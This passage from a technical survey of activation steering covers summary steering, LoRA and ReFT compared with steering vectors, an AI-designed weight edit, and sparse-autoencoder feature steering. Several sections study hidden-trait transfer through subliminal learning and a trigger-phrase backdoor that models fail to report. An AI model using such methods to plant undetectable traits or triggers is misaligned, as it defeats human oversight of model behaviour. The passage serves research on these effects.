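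Toxicity was much harder to induce, probably because of the models' safety training. Summaries from the 8-billion-parameter Llama showed almost no toxicity until α reached 2, by which point the text had badly deteriorated. At high strengths, models often repeated the same swear words over and over. In a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, steering toward toxicity also made sentiment more negative, but steering sentiment barely changed toxicity.

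High steering strengths damaged the summaries in every model. The table shows GPT-5 mini's ratings, from 0 to 1, of summaries that Braun and colleagues steered for readability. Positive strengths push toward simple language and negative ones toward complex language.

| Strength α | Simplicity | Fluency | Faithfulness to the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.68 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
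| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.93 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.91 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.92 |
| 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.84 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.37 |

A strength of 0.5 already achieved all the simplification on offer. Stronger pushes only made the summaries less fluent and less accurate.

Sentiment steering also led models to contradict their sources more often. In 25 summaries per setting from the 1-billion-parameter Llama, human checkers found 4 contradictions without steering, 9 at α = 1.5 and 10 at α = −1.5. The counts for the 8-billion-parameter model were 1, 4 and 3. Readability steering caused fewer contradictions in the smaller model, with 5 and 7 at the same two steering strengths. These samples are small, but the pattern makes sense because a model can simplify any article without changing its claims, while a cheerful summary of bad news has to omit or invent something.

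Steering required less strength when combined with a matching instruction. For a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model, strengths of ±0.5 with a prompt moved average sentiment to about ±0.5, while steering alone needed roughly ±1.5 to do the same. The lower strength is useful in practice because the text usually kept its quality at strengths below 1. Above 1, combining steering with an instruction could damage the text more than steering alone.

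Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the vector at tokens whose activations already lay further along it than the average positive example. This reduced the damage but weakened the control.

### A continuous scale from simple to expert

Wang and colleagues wanted to vary a model's writing smoothly between two styles, such as explanations for beginners and for experts. An existing method finetunes a small adapter, a trained change to the model's weights, for each style and then interpolates between the two. They argue that such adapters also learn quirks of their training texts. In their tests, the interpolated model wrote answers of about 100 tokens, like its training texts, while other methods produced answers of about 500. The interpolation also worked only between the two trained styles, and the text collapsed when it was pushed beyond either one.

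The Causal-Steer method still trains adapters but uses them only to find a steering vector. The usual approach compares activations from two texts in one model, whereas Causal-Steer runs the same text through the model with and without the adapter and subtracts the activations. Because the text is identical, the effect of its subject should largely cancel out, so the training texts don't need to be paired with contrasting ones.

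The researchers keep the eight directions along which these differences vary most. They then take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the differences, so that unusual texts have less influence. They scale the result to length 1 and add it to the MLP outputs of layers 18 to 23.

On Qwen, Causal-Steer reached difficulty ratings of 8.42 for complex answers and 2.77 for simple ones. The plain difference in means, averaged over tokens, reached 8.00 and 2.85. Most of the improvement over last-token vectors therefore came from averaging over tokens, not from the adapters. Causal-Steer's advantage was larger for formality. When steering toward formal text, it scored 8.61 out of 10, compared with 6.83 for the difference in means and 7.58 for interpolation. All three scored between 2.2 and 2.4 when steering toward informal text.

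Simpler answers were less scientifically accurate, particularly in Llama 3.1 8B. Its simple answers scored 4.06 out of 10 for accuracy with Causal-Steer and 7.26 with interpolation, although the interpolated answers were less simple. Steering toward complexity also made the text more formal.

The evidence about answer length supports the criticism of interpolation. But comparing two models on the same text removes only what comes from that text. If the adapter has learned a habit from its training corpus, the difference between the models can include that habit too. So although Causal-Steer avoided the short answers, its vector may contain more than style.

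### A change of attitude, or just more cheerful words?

A sentiment vector could change the opinion that a text expresses, or it could simply make words like "great" more likely everywhere. LM-Steer, a method from Han, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models*, helps to separate these possibilities. A model's score for each possible next word is c·e, where c is the final activation and e is the word's output embedding. LM-Steer leaves c alone and changes every embedding with one trained matrix W:

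e' = e + εWe

Here ε sets the strength. Training chooses W so that the model with a positive ε predicts positive texts well and the model with a negative ε predicts negative texts well. The new score for a word is

c·e' = c·e + ε c·(We)

The added term depends on both the word and the context, so "great" can get a large bonus in one sentence and a penalty in another. Adding a fixed vector b to the final activation is more limited:

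(c + b)·e = c·e + b·e

Each word then gets the same bonus, b·e, in every sentence. Han and colleagues call a method that learns such fixed bonuses a soft blacklist, and they compared it with LM-Steer in the 762-million-parameter GPT-2.

After neutral openings, a sentiment classifier rated 86.4% of continuations positive with fixed bonuses and 90.7% with LM-Steer, compared with 50.0% for the original model. After openings that the original model always continued negatively, the shares were 25.6% and 41.2%. Favouring cheerful words was therefore nearly enough to make the text positive after neutral openings, but much less effective after the negative-leaning ones. The fixed bonuses also made the text less fluent. Its perplexity, which measures how poorly another language model predicts the text, was 99, compared with 41 for LM-Steer.

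Later layers can respond differently in each context to a vector added in a middle layer, so its effects are not limited to fixed bonuses. Tigges and colleagues found that the sentiment direction in middle layers reflects more than individual words. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the smallest GPT-2 first represents "fail" and "doubt" as negative, then as positive after several layers. Sentiment measured along the difference in means reversed between the first and tenth layers in 89% of 27 such examples.

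Some steered texts do show a change of attitude. Konen and colleagues asked Alpaca how it would respond to a rude customer. It apologised and offered to help when steered toward joy, but when steered toward anger it wrote "I cannot allow you to speak to me in this manner", which contains no obviously angry word. In the study by Braun and colleagues, the small Llama's unsteered summary of an article about the airline Finnair reported criticism on social media. With positive steering, the model wrote that people had praised the airline. However, steering it strongly away from toxicity made it list words such as "positive", "supportive" and "generous" without forming sentences.

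Automatic sentiment scores do not separate these cases well. Braun and colleagues used both VADER, which scores words from a list and applies some rules for negation, and a classifier that reads the whole text. At α = 2, the small Llama's scores rose by 0.88 on VADER and 0.85 on the classifier. This agreement is some evidence that steering does more than add words from VADER's list, but a trained classifier also relies on cheerful words, so it could be wrong in the same way.

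A more informative test would compare texts with equally cheerful vocabulary. Researchers could add a fixed bonus to an unsteered model's scores for positive words, choosing its size so that the reviews contain as many of these words as the steered reviews do. Readers who don't know which method produced each review would judge whether its writer would go back to the restaurant. If the steered reviews seemed more favourable, the vector must have changed more than the frequency of positive words. Researchers could also avoid cheerful words by asking the model for a star rating or a yes-or-no recommendation.

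Phrases such as "not disappointing" and "hardly a success" are another useful check, because their sentiment is the opposite of what "disappointing" and "success" suggest. For summaries, readers also need to compare each claim with the source. Otherwise, a summary containing good news from the article would get the same sentiment score as one containing invented good news.

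## Low-rank adapters and their relation to steering vectors

A steering vector normally shifts every activation it is applied to in the same direction and by the same amount. An adapter, which is a small set of extra weights trained while the original model stays frozen, can shift each activation differently. But some adapters add nearly the same vector to every activation, and a fixed vector can then reproduce much of their effect.

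### Low-rank adaptation

Full finetuning can change every number in a weight matrix W. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and others introduced in 2021, leaves W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W' = W + BA

If W has d_out rows and d_in columns, then B has d_out rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d_in columns. The rank r is much smaller than d_out and d_in. *Constitutional adapters* (2026), for instance, uses a rank of 4.

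A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A have 32,768 weights each, so researchers train 65,536 weights, or 1/256 as many.

Training works as in ordinary finetuning. The model predicts example texts, such as answers in archaic English, one token at a time, and gradient descent adjusts B and A to improve the predictions. B starts at zero, so the adapter initially has no effect. After training, one can add BA to W permanently, so the model runs as fast as the original. One can also multiply BA by a number s between 0 and 1 to weaken the change.

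For an input vector x, the adapted matrix outputs Wx + B(Ax). The product Ax is a list of r numbers, and B(Ax) is the sum of B's r columns weighted by those numbers. A rank-8 adapter can therefore add only combinations of eight fixed vectors, although the combination can differ from token to token.

### Representation finetuning

Representation finetuning (ReFT), which Wu and others introduced in 2024, trains a change to the activations instead of the weights. Its main version, LoReFT, replaces an activation h with

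h' = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The r rows of the matrix R are perpendicular directions of length 1. W is a newly trained matrix of the same shape, separate from the model's own weights, and b is a list of r numbers. Rh gives the activation's current components along the r directions, and Wh + b gives the components it should have. Subtracting the first from the second gives the required change, which Rᵀ converts back into a vector in activation space, so the activation changes only along those r directions.

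Steering by addition is the special case where r = 1 and W = R. R then contains a single direction v, and Wh and Rh cancel, leaving h' = h + bv, the steering equation with strength b.

If W is zero, the component along v becomes exactly b, whatever it was before. In the earlier steering example, the activation (1, 2, 0, −1) had a component of 1.2 along v = (0, 0.6, 0.8, 0), and steering with a strength of 5 raised it to 6.2. With W = 0 and b = 5, LoReFT adds only 3.8v, which brings the component to 5. It would also lower a component of 7 to 5. If v controlled formality, this setting would give every token the same level of formality, whereas adding a fixed vector would make already formal text even more formal.

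ReFT-r1, which Wu and colleagues developed for AxBench, trains a single vector w both to detect a concept and to steer toward it. The detection score at token i is

aᵢ = max(0, w·hᵢ)

During training, the method averages the k highest scores in a text and adds this average, m, times the vector w to the activation at every token. The loss measures how badly the steered model predicts a text that contains the concept, and it also penalises scores outside the top k so that w responds to only a few tokens.

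ReFT-r1 computes its loss after the model's later layers, unlike a linear probe, so a direction can lower the loss only if it changes the model's output. After training, researchers can choose how strongly to add w, as with any other steering vector.

### When an adapter amounts to a fixed vector

The connection is easiest to see at rank 1, where B is a single column b and A is a single row aᵀ:

W'x = Wx + (aᵀx)b

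*RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* (2026) describes a rank-1 LoRA as a steering vector whose strength depends on the input. If W is the last matrix of an attention or MLP block, its output goes into the residual stream, so b acts as the steering vector and the scalar aᵀx as its strength α. In other matrices, such as those that determine which tokens an attention head attends to, the added vector first passes through a nonlinear step, so the match is not exact.

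Suppose aᵀx is 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1 at three tokens. Adding the fixed vector 5b at each token would have almost the same effect as the adapter. If the values were instead 0, 5 and 10, the average would still be 5, but adding 5b would change the first token, which the adapter would leave unchanged, and would change the third only half as much as the adapter would.

We can measure how much a fixed vector misses. The best constant strength is the average of aᵀx, and the mean squared error that remains is the variance. The constant therefore accounts for this share of the adapter's mean squared push:

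mean² / (mean² + variance)

The share is over 99.9% in the first case and 60% in the second. It describes the size of the push, not its effect on the text, which could depend mostly on a few tokens.

A fixed vector acts as a constant term, or bias, but many current models have no bias terms. In such a model, weight training can add a constant only by using some part of the input x that hardly changes.

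Syed (2026), in *A Bias in Disguise*, found that training did exactly this in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small model. When it reasons before answering, the model tends to repeat itself until it runs out of space. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, it finished its reasoning on only one or two of 500 mathematics problems. Syed finetuned the 1,398 existing weights with the largest gradients on the model's own correct answers. Almost two thirds of these weights were in just four columns of matrices in the first three layers.

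Each column of a matrix multiplies one entry of x, so changing a single column is a rank-1 edit in which aᵀx is that entry. For these four columns, the entry's mean was 4.8 to 40 times its standard deviation. By the formula above, a constant accounts for at least 96% of the push from each column.

Syed then trained only those four columns, calculated the average vector that the edit added in each of the three layers, and added these vectors to the unedited model. On 96 problems, the model with the vectors scored 45.8%, compared with 42.7% for the edited model and 11.5% for the original. It finished its reasoning on 57 problems, while the edited model finished on 69, so the vectors reproduced the gain in accuracy but not the whole change in behaviour. The vectors' location also mattered, since adding their sum to the first layer alone left accuracy at about 21% on the full test.

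### One direction from a rank-64 adapter

Finetuning can teach a model things that no single training example states. A model that learns the distances and compass directions from "City 12345" to other cities may then be able to name the city. Researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) examined the adapters that produce it in Gemma 3 12B.

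A rank-64 adapter trained on one layer's MLP output matrix could add combinations of up to 64 vectors. Among the 40 vectors it added at 20 tokens of a training example and 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, nearly every pair had a cosine close to 1 or −1, so the adapter was using a single direction.

However, cosine similarity does not measure length, and the researchers also ignored its sign, so the result does not show whether the adapter pushed equally hard at every token, or even in the same direction. Replacing the adapter with a fixed vector is a better test. In a task where the model had to work out a hidden function such as 3x + 2, vectors extracted from the adapter matched its performance in early layers, but their results varied more and they generalised less well.

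Wang, Engels and colleagues also trained steering vectors from scratch, which matched or outperformed the adapters on every task except one with a hidden trigger. In the city and function tasks, though, they added the vector only at the code name, so they had already chosen where to intervene, which an adapter has to learn.

In the task closest to style, the researchers trained the model to choose either risky or safe options without labelling them as such. The model could then describe its own attitude to risk. A constant push toward caution would explain both the choices and the description. When the researchers compared the vector from an adapter trained on safe choices with the model's output vocabulary, the closest words included "cautious", "lowering" and terms for "reduce" in several languages.

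There may be no single correct vector for a given behaviour. In the function task, training with different random seeds produced vectors with low cosine similarities to one another. The vectors were also unlike the obvious candidate, the activation for the real function minus the activation for its code name.

### Learning a vector from unrelated text

In one example of subliminal learning, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, have it write number sequences, and remove any that refer to the trait. They then finetune a "student", a copy of the same original model, on the remaining sequences. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than the original model does.

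Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, traced much of this effect to one vector. Their teacher vector was the difference in mean activations between an instruction to love cats and a neutral instruction. A student vector was the average change in activations caused by finetuning a rank-8 adapter on 10,000 examples. The student vector aligned more closely with the teacher vector as training went on. In students trained on numbers from a neutral teacher, the cosine similarity between the two vectors stayed near 0.1.

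They then removed the teacher vector from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, and the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they reset the component of the finetuned student's activations along its own vector to the original model's value, the preference fell by more than half. Adding the student vector to the original Qwen 2.5 7B reproduced only part of the adapter's effect. One vector was therefore the main mechanism, but the adapter had also learned something else.

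Blank and colleagues also steered teachers with vectors for happiness, Shakespearean and pirate language, conciseness and nature, then trained students on the teachers' number sequences. The students' ordinary writing shifted toward these styles. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang barely changed the teacher's writing or the students', although the students' activations still moved toward the steered model's. Across 16 animals, preferences transferred better when direct steering was more successful, with a correlation of 0.75.

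The result depended on the kind of finetuning. When the researchers finetuned all the weights instead of training an adapter, preferences for animals did not transfer in any of three models, and student models learned the steering vectors less consistently. This suggests that an adapter's limited rank encourages solutions close to a single vector.

If a steered or specially instructed copy of a model writes the training texts for that model's style adapter, the adapter may also pick up the copy's other traits, including ones that nobody could find by reading the texts.

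### Converting adapters into vectors

If an adapter often acts like a vector, it should be possible to calculate which one. Kunda, Kurz and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order Steering*, do this by asking how an activation begins to change as the adapter is turned up from zero. Write h(x, s) for the activation on input x when BA is multiplied by s. For small s,

h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s g(x)

where g(x) is the derivative with respect to s at s = 0. Averaging g(x) over many prompts gives the steering vector. For a rank-1 adapter on a matrix that writes into the residual stream, g(x) is (aᵀx)b, so the method yields b multiplied by the average of aᵀx. This is the best constant from the three-token example.

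The approximation can be wrong because the activation may not change in proportion to s and because g(x) may differ between prompts. Kunda and colleagues prove upper limits for both errors, so one can estimate in advance how closely a vector will follow its adapter. Causal-Steer also derives vectors from adapters, but it uses the full difference that an adapter makes at normal strength, whereas first-order steering uses the initial rate of change.

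The researchers trained rank-8 adapters for three styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points, and exaggerated archaic language. GPT-5.5 rewrote about 10,000 chatbot answers in each style. The table shows the share of outputs in which a trained classifier detected the target style, averaged over three models of at most 7 billion parameters and over every combination of styles that included the target.

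| Style | Difference in means, one layer | First-order vector, one layer | Adapters, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analogies | 2.1% | 20.2% | 74.2% |
| Bullet points | 42.9% | 63.5% | 94.3% |
| Archaic language | 37.3% | 44.2% | 66.1% |
| Average | 27.4% | 42.6% | 78.2% |

The difference in means came from the same datasets, so the first-order vectors did not do better because of extra data. A plausible reason is that adapter training depends on what changes the output, while a difference in means includes whatever distinguishes the two sets of texts. Adding training terms that reduce the approximation error raised the average for first-order vectors to 46.4%. The best competing steering method, which adjusts the strength of its intervention to each activation, reached 30.3%.

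Most of this lead comes from the 3-billion-parameter Qwen, where the plain first-order vectors averaged 55.4% and the best competing method averaged 25.4%. In the small Gemma 4 model, they averaged 31.8% and 31.3%, and either method produced hardly any outputs containing an analogy.

The adapters did far better than the vectors made from them, but the adapters also acted at every layer and could respond to context, while the vectors acted at one layer and could not. The gap was especially large for analogies, perhaps because an analogy has to be planned around the question, whereas bullet points look much the same in any answer. The number of layers could also explain the gap, and the experiment did not test the two explanations separately.

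### GPT-6 Astra's edit of a small model

A weight edit designed by an AI model is a clear example of a push that varies with context. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to make Qwen3.5-0.8B, the small model that Syed studied, better at mathematics without gradient training. Astra changed 0.016% of the weights, and accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

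The researchers presented this as a model reading and writing weights "natively", but others soon objected that the technique was more familiar. Honnibal (2026), in *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post*, pointed out that Astra wrote Python programs and could run the small model on up to 50 batches of problems. Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"*, showed that the edit is a form of activation steering whose strength depends on the current activation.

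*Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) sets out the algebra. Astra wrote four pairs of short texts, each with a productive piece of reasoning and a version that looped. It then took the difference in means between the looping and productive texts and scaled it to length 1 to get a direction u.

Astra then chose 64 MLP neurons in each of two layers, the ones that pushed hardest along u in looping text, and changed each neuron's output vector w:

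w' = w − 6(u·w)u

Subtracting (u·w)u once would remove the neuron's component along u. Subtracting it six times reverses the component and makes it five times as large, so a neuron that used to push toward looping now pushes away from it. Every change is a multiple of u, which means that the whole edit to a layer's matrix has rank 1:

ΔW = uaᵀ

The vector a has the entry −6(u·w) for each edited neuron and zero everywhere else. If x lists the values of the layer's neurons at a token, the edit adds (aᵀx)u to the residual stream. Astra in effect built a rank-1 adapter by hand, with the steering vector u as its b. The direction mattered. A control edit along a random direction scored 12.5% on practice problems, close to the original model's 9%, while editing every neuron along u scored between 33% and 48%.

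The strength of the push varied a great deal here, unlike in the nearly constant columns of Syed's edit. Syed measured the average push at 0.93 times its standard deviation in one layer and 0.76 times in the other. By the formula above, a constant push would account for only 46% and 37% of the mean squared push. The push was also about 40 to 56% larger in looping text, where it was needed, than in reasoning that reached an end.

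A more careful choice of *a* can improve on Astra's version. Wang, Hsu and colleagues kept the direction *u* and trained a "sensing vector" to set the strength, which made the edit more effective. Barry used linear programming to find values of *a* that push strongly on looping tokens and barely affect productive ones. This matched Astra's result on MATH-500 (51.7% against 50.9%) while changing an eighth as many weights. But Barry also argues that a steering vector has the same effect, so stopping the loops may not require a push that varies between tokens.

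Syed's comparison of the two edits suggests that the two kinds of push have different strengths. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, Syed's 1,398-weight edit scored 39.5% and Astra's 6.7%, but with 32,768 tokens, Astra's led by 52.1% to 45.7%. Models with Syed's edit finished early but got 52.2% of their finished answers right, compared with 76.8% for Astra's. Adding a larger edit of Syed's at half strength to Astra's gave 62.2%. The contrast cannot be attributed to context alone, because the edits also differ in layer and direction, and part of Syed's may not be constant.

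### What the extra freedom allows and costs

An adapter's effect can be strong at one token, absent at the next and reversed at another. With a rank above 1, the adapter can also push in different directions at different tokens. It could learn to make a model formal in letters and casual in chat, whereas a fixed vector would move both toward the same style. An adapter can also change the matrices that determine which earlier words an attention head uses. *Constitutional adapters* describes a compromise that keeps one direction but uses a small trained function of the activation to set its strength at each token.

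Even a fixed vector can produce behaviour that depends on context. Wang, Engels and colleagues trained a single vector to make a model choose risky options when a trigger phrase appeared in the prompt and safe ones otherwise. They always added it at the last token, and the model followed the rule almost perfectly on new examples of the same kind. The vector appeared to work by changing what the last token attended to, since the trigger stopped working when the researchers restored the original attention queries there. However, both this model and models with adapters failed to report that they had a trigger.

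An adapter's extra freedom does not always help. In tests on models that generate images and video, *RL Post-Training in Diffusion Transformers Is Activation Steering* found no advantage for a LoRA over steering vectors of the same total size. By contrast, *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* reports that a direction in weight space often generalises further than activation steering. This direction is the difference between the weight changes from finetuning one model toward a trait, such as flattering the user, and those from finetuning another toward the opposite. Subtracting them should cancel habits that both models learned from the format of their training texts.

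Adapters usually need more examples than vectors do, though the number varies widely. Kunda and colleagues prepared about 10,000 examples per style, and they list the data and finetuning their method requires as a limitation. The vectors that Braun and colleagues used to steer summaries hardly changed direction beyond the first 100 pairs of sentences. Yet Syed got most of the improvement in the small Qwen model from 50 training examples, perhaps because the model could already solve the problems and only had to stop repeating itself. A new style that the model rarely produces may take more examples.

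More trainable weights also give a model more ways to fit its training texts without learning the intended property. Wang, Engels and colleagues found that adapters on every layer almost completely failed the out-of-context tests for hidden functions and cities, while an adapter on one well-chosen layer could pass the function test reliably and the city test sometimes. They attribute the difference to overfitting. Style adapters can fail similarly. In the Causal-Steer experiments, the interpolated adapters reproduced the length of their training answers. A single vector has less capacity to learn such details.

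## Steering with features from sparse autoencoders

The methods described so far start with a property the researcher has chosen, such as cheerfulness, and compute a direction for it from examples. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands or millions of directions from ordinary, unlabeled text, and the researcher then searches them for one that changes the property of interest.

### The superposition argument

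If each activation has 4,096 numbers, at most 4,096 directions can be perpendicular to one another, but a language model has to represent far more concepts than that. According to the superposition hypothesis, models represent them with directions that are almost perpendicular. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.016, so adding one concept's direction barely changes the component along another's.

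These small overlaps add up when many concepts are active at once. With 100 concepts active at a strength of 1, the overlaps add an error of about 0.16 to the component along any one of them. With 10,000, the error would be about 1.6, which is larger than the signal of 1. Superposition therefore works only if few concepts are active at a time.

If the hypothesis is right, a single neuron will often respond to several unrelated concepts, although some researchers dispute how mixed neurons are. An SAE is meant to find the underlying directions by approximating each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. This assumes that only a few directions are active at once.

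### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE is a network with two layers. The first, called the encoder, takes an activation h and computes a value for every feature i:

zᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)

The second, the decoder, rebuilds the activation by adding up fixed directions dᵢ, each multiplied by its feature's value:

ĥ = b_dec + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts e, b, d and b_dec to minimise the average of

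‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction loss and the second is the sparsity penalty. Suppose the SAE could rebuild part of an activation equally well with one feature at a value of 5 or with two perpendicular features at 3 and 4, where every feature's direction has length 1. The penalty would be 5λ for one feature and 7λ for two, so training favours the single feature. Without the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the values and lengthening the directions, without becoming any sparser. Many newer SAEs enforce sparsity more directly, by keeping only the k largest values or by setting every value below a learned threshold to zero.

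Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three SAEs on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token, and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. The larger SAEs had a higher share of features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, reaching about 65% in the largest.

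*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) describes SAE features as linear probes without known labels. The encoder vector eᵢ corresponds to a probe's weights, and the decoder vector dᵢ is what the feature adds to the activation. Researchers normally steer with dᵢ, for much the same reason that they prefer the difference in means to a probe.

### Adding a feature or clamping it

The simplest way to steer with a feature is to use its decoder direction as the steering vector:

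h' = h + αdᵢ

*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) does this with α = 5 while the model generates text.

Clamping sets the feature to a chosen value c instead. In the version that Jørgensen and Hansen use, the software encodes the activation, saves the reconstruction error h − ĥ, replaces zᵢ with c, decodes the result and adds the error back. Every term except feature i's cancels, which leaves

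h' = h + (c − zᵢ)dᵢ

Setting the feature to c = 10 adds 7dᵢ to a token where its value is 3, 10dᵢ where it is 0, and −4dᵢ where it is 14. Adding with α = 10 would give all three tokens 10dᵢ. If the software leaves out the saved error, it also discards whatever the SAE failed to reconstruct, which for Claude 3 Sonnet could be as much as 35% of the variance.

The choice between clamping a feature and adding a fixed vector matters most when suppressing a style. Clamping a rudeness feature to zero changes only the tokens where the feature is active, while subtracting a fixed vector also changes tokens that had no rudeness in them. When adding a style that the text lacks, the two methods are nearly the same because the feature is at zero almost everywhere.

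Templeton and colleagues found a feature that responds to mentions and pictures of the Golden Gate Bridge. When they clamped it to ten times its highest observed value, Claude began to describe itself as the bridge. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a forum post, points out that the label fits only very high values. By Anthropic's own ratings, text with a median value for this feature was irrelevant to the bridge. This criticism matters more for explaining the model than for steering it, since steering often uses high values. But it means a feature's label may not predict the effect of weak steering.

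### A feature that detects a concept may not produce it

Researchers usually label a feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and asking a language model what they have in common. The label describes what the encoder detects but, as with probes, does not establish how adding dᵢ affects later layers.

In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) score each feature separately on detection and effect. For both scores, they multiply the feature's direction by the matrix that converts the final activation into a value for each token, and keep the 20 tokens with the highest values. The detection score, called the input score, is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that appear in this list.

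For the output score, they run the model on the neutral opening "In my experience," with the feature turned up strongly. They then take the listed token that the model ranks highest and compute

P = (1 − r/V) p

where r is the token's rank, V is the size of the vocabulary and p is the token's probability. The output score is P with the feature turned up minus P without it. A score near 1 means that turning up the feature makes the model almost certain to write one of the feature's own words.

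One feature had an input score of 0.82 because it responded to the word "primary", but its output score was 0.000005. When steered with this feature at a high strength, the model wrote "school" over and over, as if each word came after "primary". A feature for hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. When steered with this one, the model continued "She saw" with "a girl in the crowd, her hair a mess".

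The researchers scored 6,800 features from two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers mostly had high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in the last third showed the opposite pattern. Features in the layers between tended to score low on both, and few features in any layer scored high on both.

Filtering features by output score improved steering. Without a filter, short steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the feature's list. This rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 for features with output scores above 0.9, while randomly selecting the same number of features produced no significant gain. But this test counts the same tokens that the output score is based on, so some of the improvement follows from how the features were selected.

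AxBench's evaluation is more independent because an LLM judge rates each text for the target concept, fluency and instruction-following. The table shows the average combined rating, out of 2, for a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model.

| Minimum output score | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| 0.0001 | 0.325 | 0.401 |
| 0.001 | 0.373 | 0.415 |
| 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
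| 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

The strictest filter raised the rating by 86% at layer 20 and by 21% at layer 31. Arad and colleagues report a larger gain, of two to three times, because they compare their results with the lower ratings that AxBench published for SAEs. Jørgensen and Hansen also dispute AxBench's ranking of SAEs below simple baselines.

The averages cover only the features that pass the filter. If the only candidate feature for formality fails, the filter prevents a wasted attempt but provides no way to steer formality. The output score probably also suits topics better than styles. A topic such as hair has its own vocabulary, but styles such as long sentences or indirect requests do not, so a feature that controlled one of them could score close to zero. *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) instead ranks features by how much they change the model's confidence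 in its next tokens. This ranking selected better features than the output score in all three models tested.

A feature's statistical association with a task can be a poor predictor of its steering effect. In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (2026), for features chosen by association, the association coefficient was typically 130 to 400 times as large as the steering effect. The two had opposite signs in 21 to 50% of cases, depending on the model.

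For example, *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (Xie, 2025) compared the most active features in Gemma 2 9B with and without an instruction to answer in JSON, a structured data format. Some, such as one for programming concepts, appeared in both conditions and were no use for steering. Three others, all with labels related to JSON, were active only with the instruction. Steering with them one at a time made the model produce valid answers 43.9%, 25.6% and 0% of the time. Steering with the difference in means achieved 97.6%, and adding the word "JSON" to the prompt achieved 67.1%.

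The two features that Xie found for lowercase writing had labels that seemed unrelated to lowercase, but steering with them worked 91.1% and 92.2% of the time, compared with 95.6% for the difference in means and 80% for a direct instruction. Anyone choosing by label would have picked the failed JSON feature and passed over both lowercase features. A practical way to choose is to steer with several candidates and read the results, ideally on varied prompts. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) reports that one feature can push the output in inconsistent directions in different contexts.

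### Choosing features with labels

Several methods use labelled examples to choose a group of features and decide how much to change each one. In SAE-SSV (supervised steering vectors), which He, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *SAE-SSV*, developed, the procedure has three stages:

1. Encode texts from two classes, such as positive and negative film reviews, and keep the 128 features whose average values differ most between the classes relative to their variation within each class.
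2. Train 50 linear classifiers on different samples of the texts, average their weights, and keep only the highest-weighted features needed to separate the classes well.
3. Train a vector v that changes only these features, starting from the difference between the classes' average feature values.

If z lists the feature values of a negative text, steering changes them to z' = z + v. The loss is

‖z' − μ₊‖² − ‖z' − μ₋‖² + L_LM + β‖v‖₁

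Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average feature values of the two classes, L_LM penalises degraded text, and the last term keeps v sparse. The first two terms expand to −2v·(μ₊ − μ₋) plus a constant, so they keep decreasing as v grows along the difference in means, rather than reaching a minimum at the centre of the positive class. The limit on v's length comes mostly from L_LM.

He et al. steered three models from negative to positive sentiment, from left-leaning to right-leaning views, and from true statements to false ones. The table shows how often GPT-4o-mini classified the output as having the target property, with the best competing steering method in brackets. The best competitor was always either a difference in means or a method that shifts the outputs of selected attention heads.

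| Model | Sentiment | Politics | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.2% (45.6%) | 60.5% (45.2%) | 34.1% (31.2%) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 52.8% (41.2%) | 61.3% (45.4%) | 31.7% (24.6%) |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.5% (42.3%) | 55.0% (39.3%) | 27.2% (21.4%) |

SAE-SSV also preserved the variety of the model's vocabulary better than these two methods did. However, GPT-4o-mini both wrote the film reviews used for sentiment and judged the results, so a second kind of judge would strengthen the evidence.

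Most of the effect came from training v. On Llama, 12.3% of unsteered texts were positive. The untrained starting vector raised this to only 13.7%, but it may have been too weak, since He and colleagues had scaled it to length 1 and the trained vector was more than nine times as long. When they trained v without L_LM, 28.6% of texts were positive and 43.3% were incoherent, repetitive or off the subject. With the full loss, only 13.3% had such problems, which fits the algebra above.

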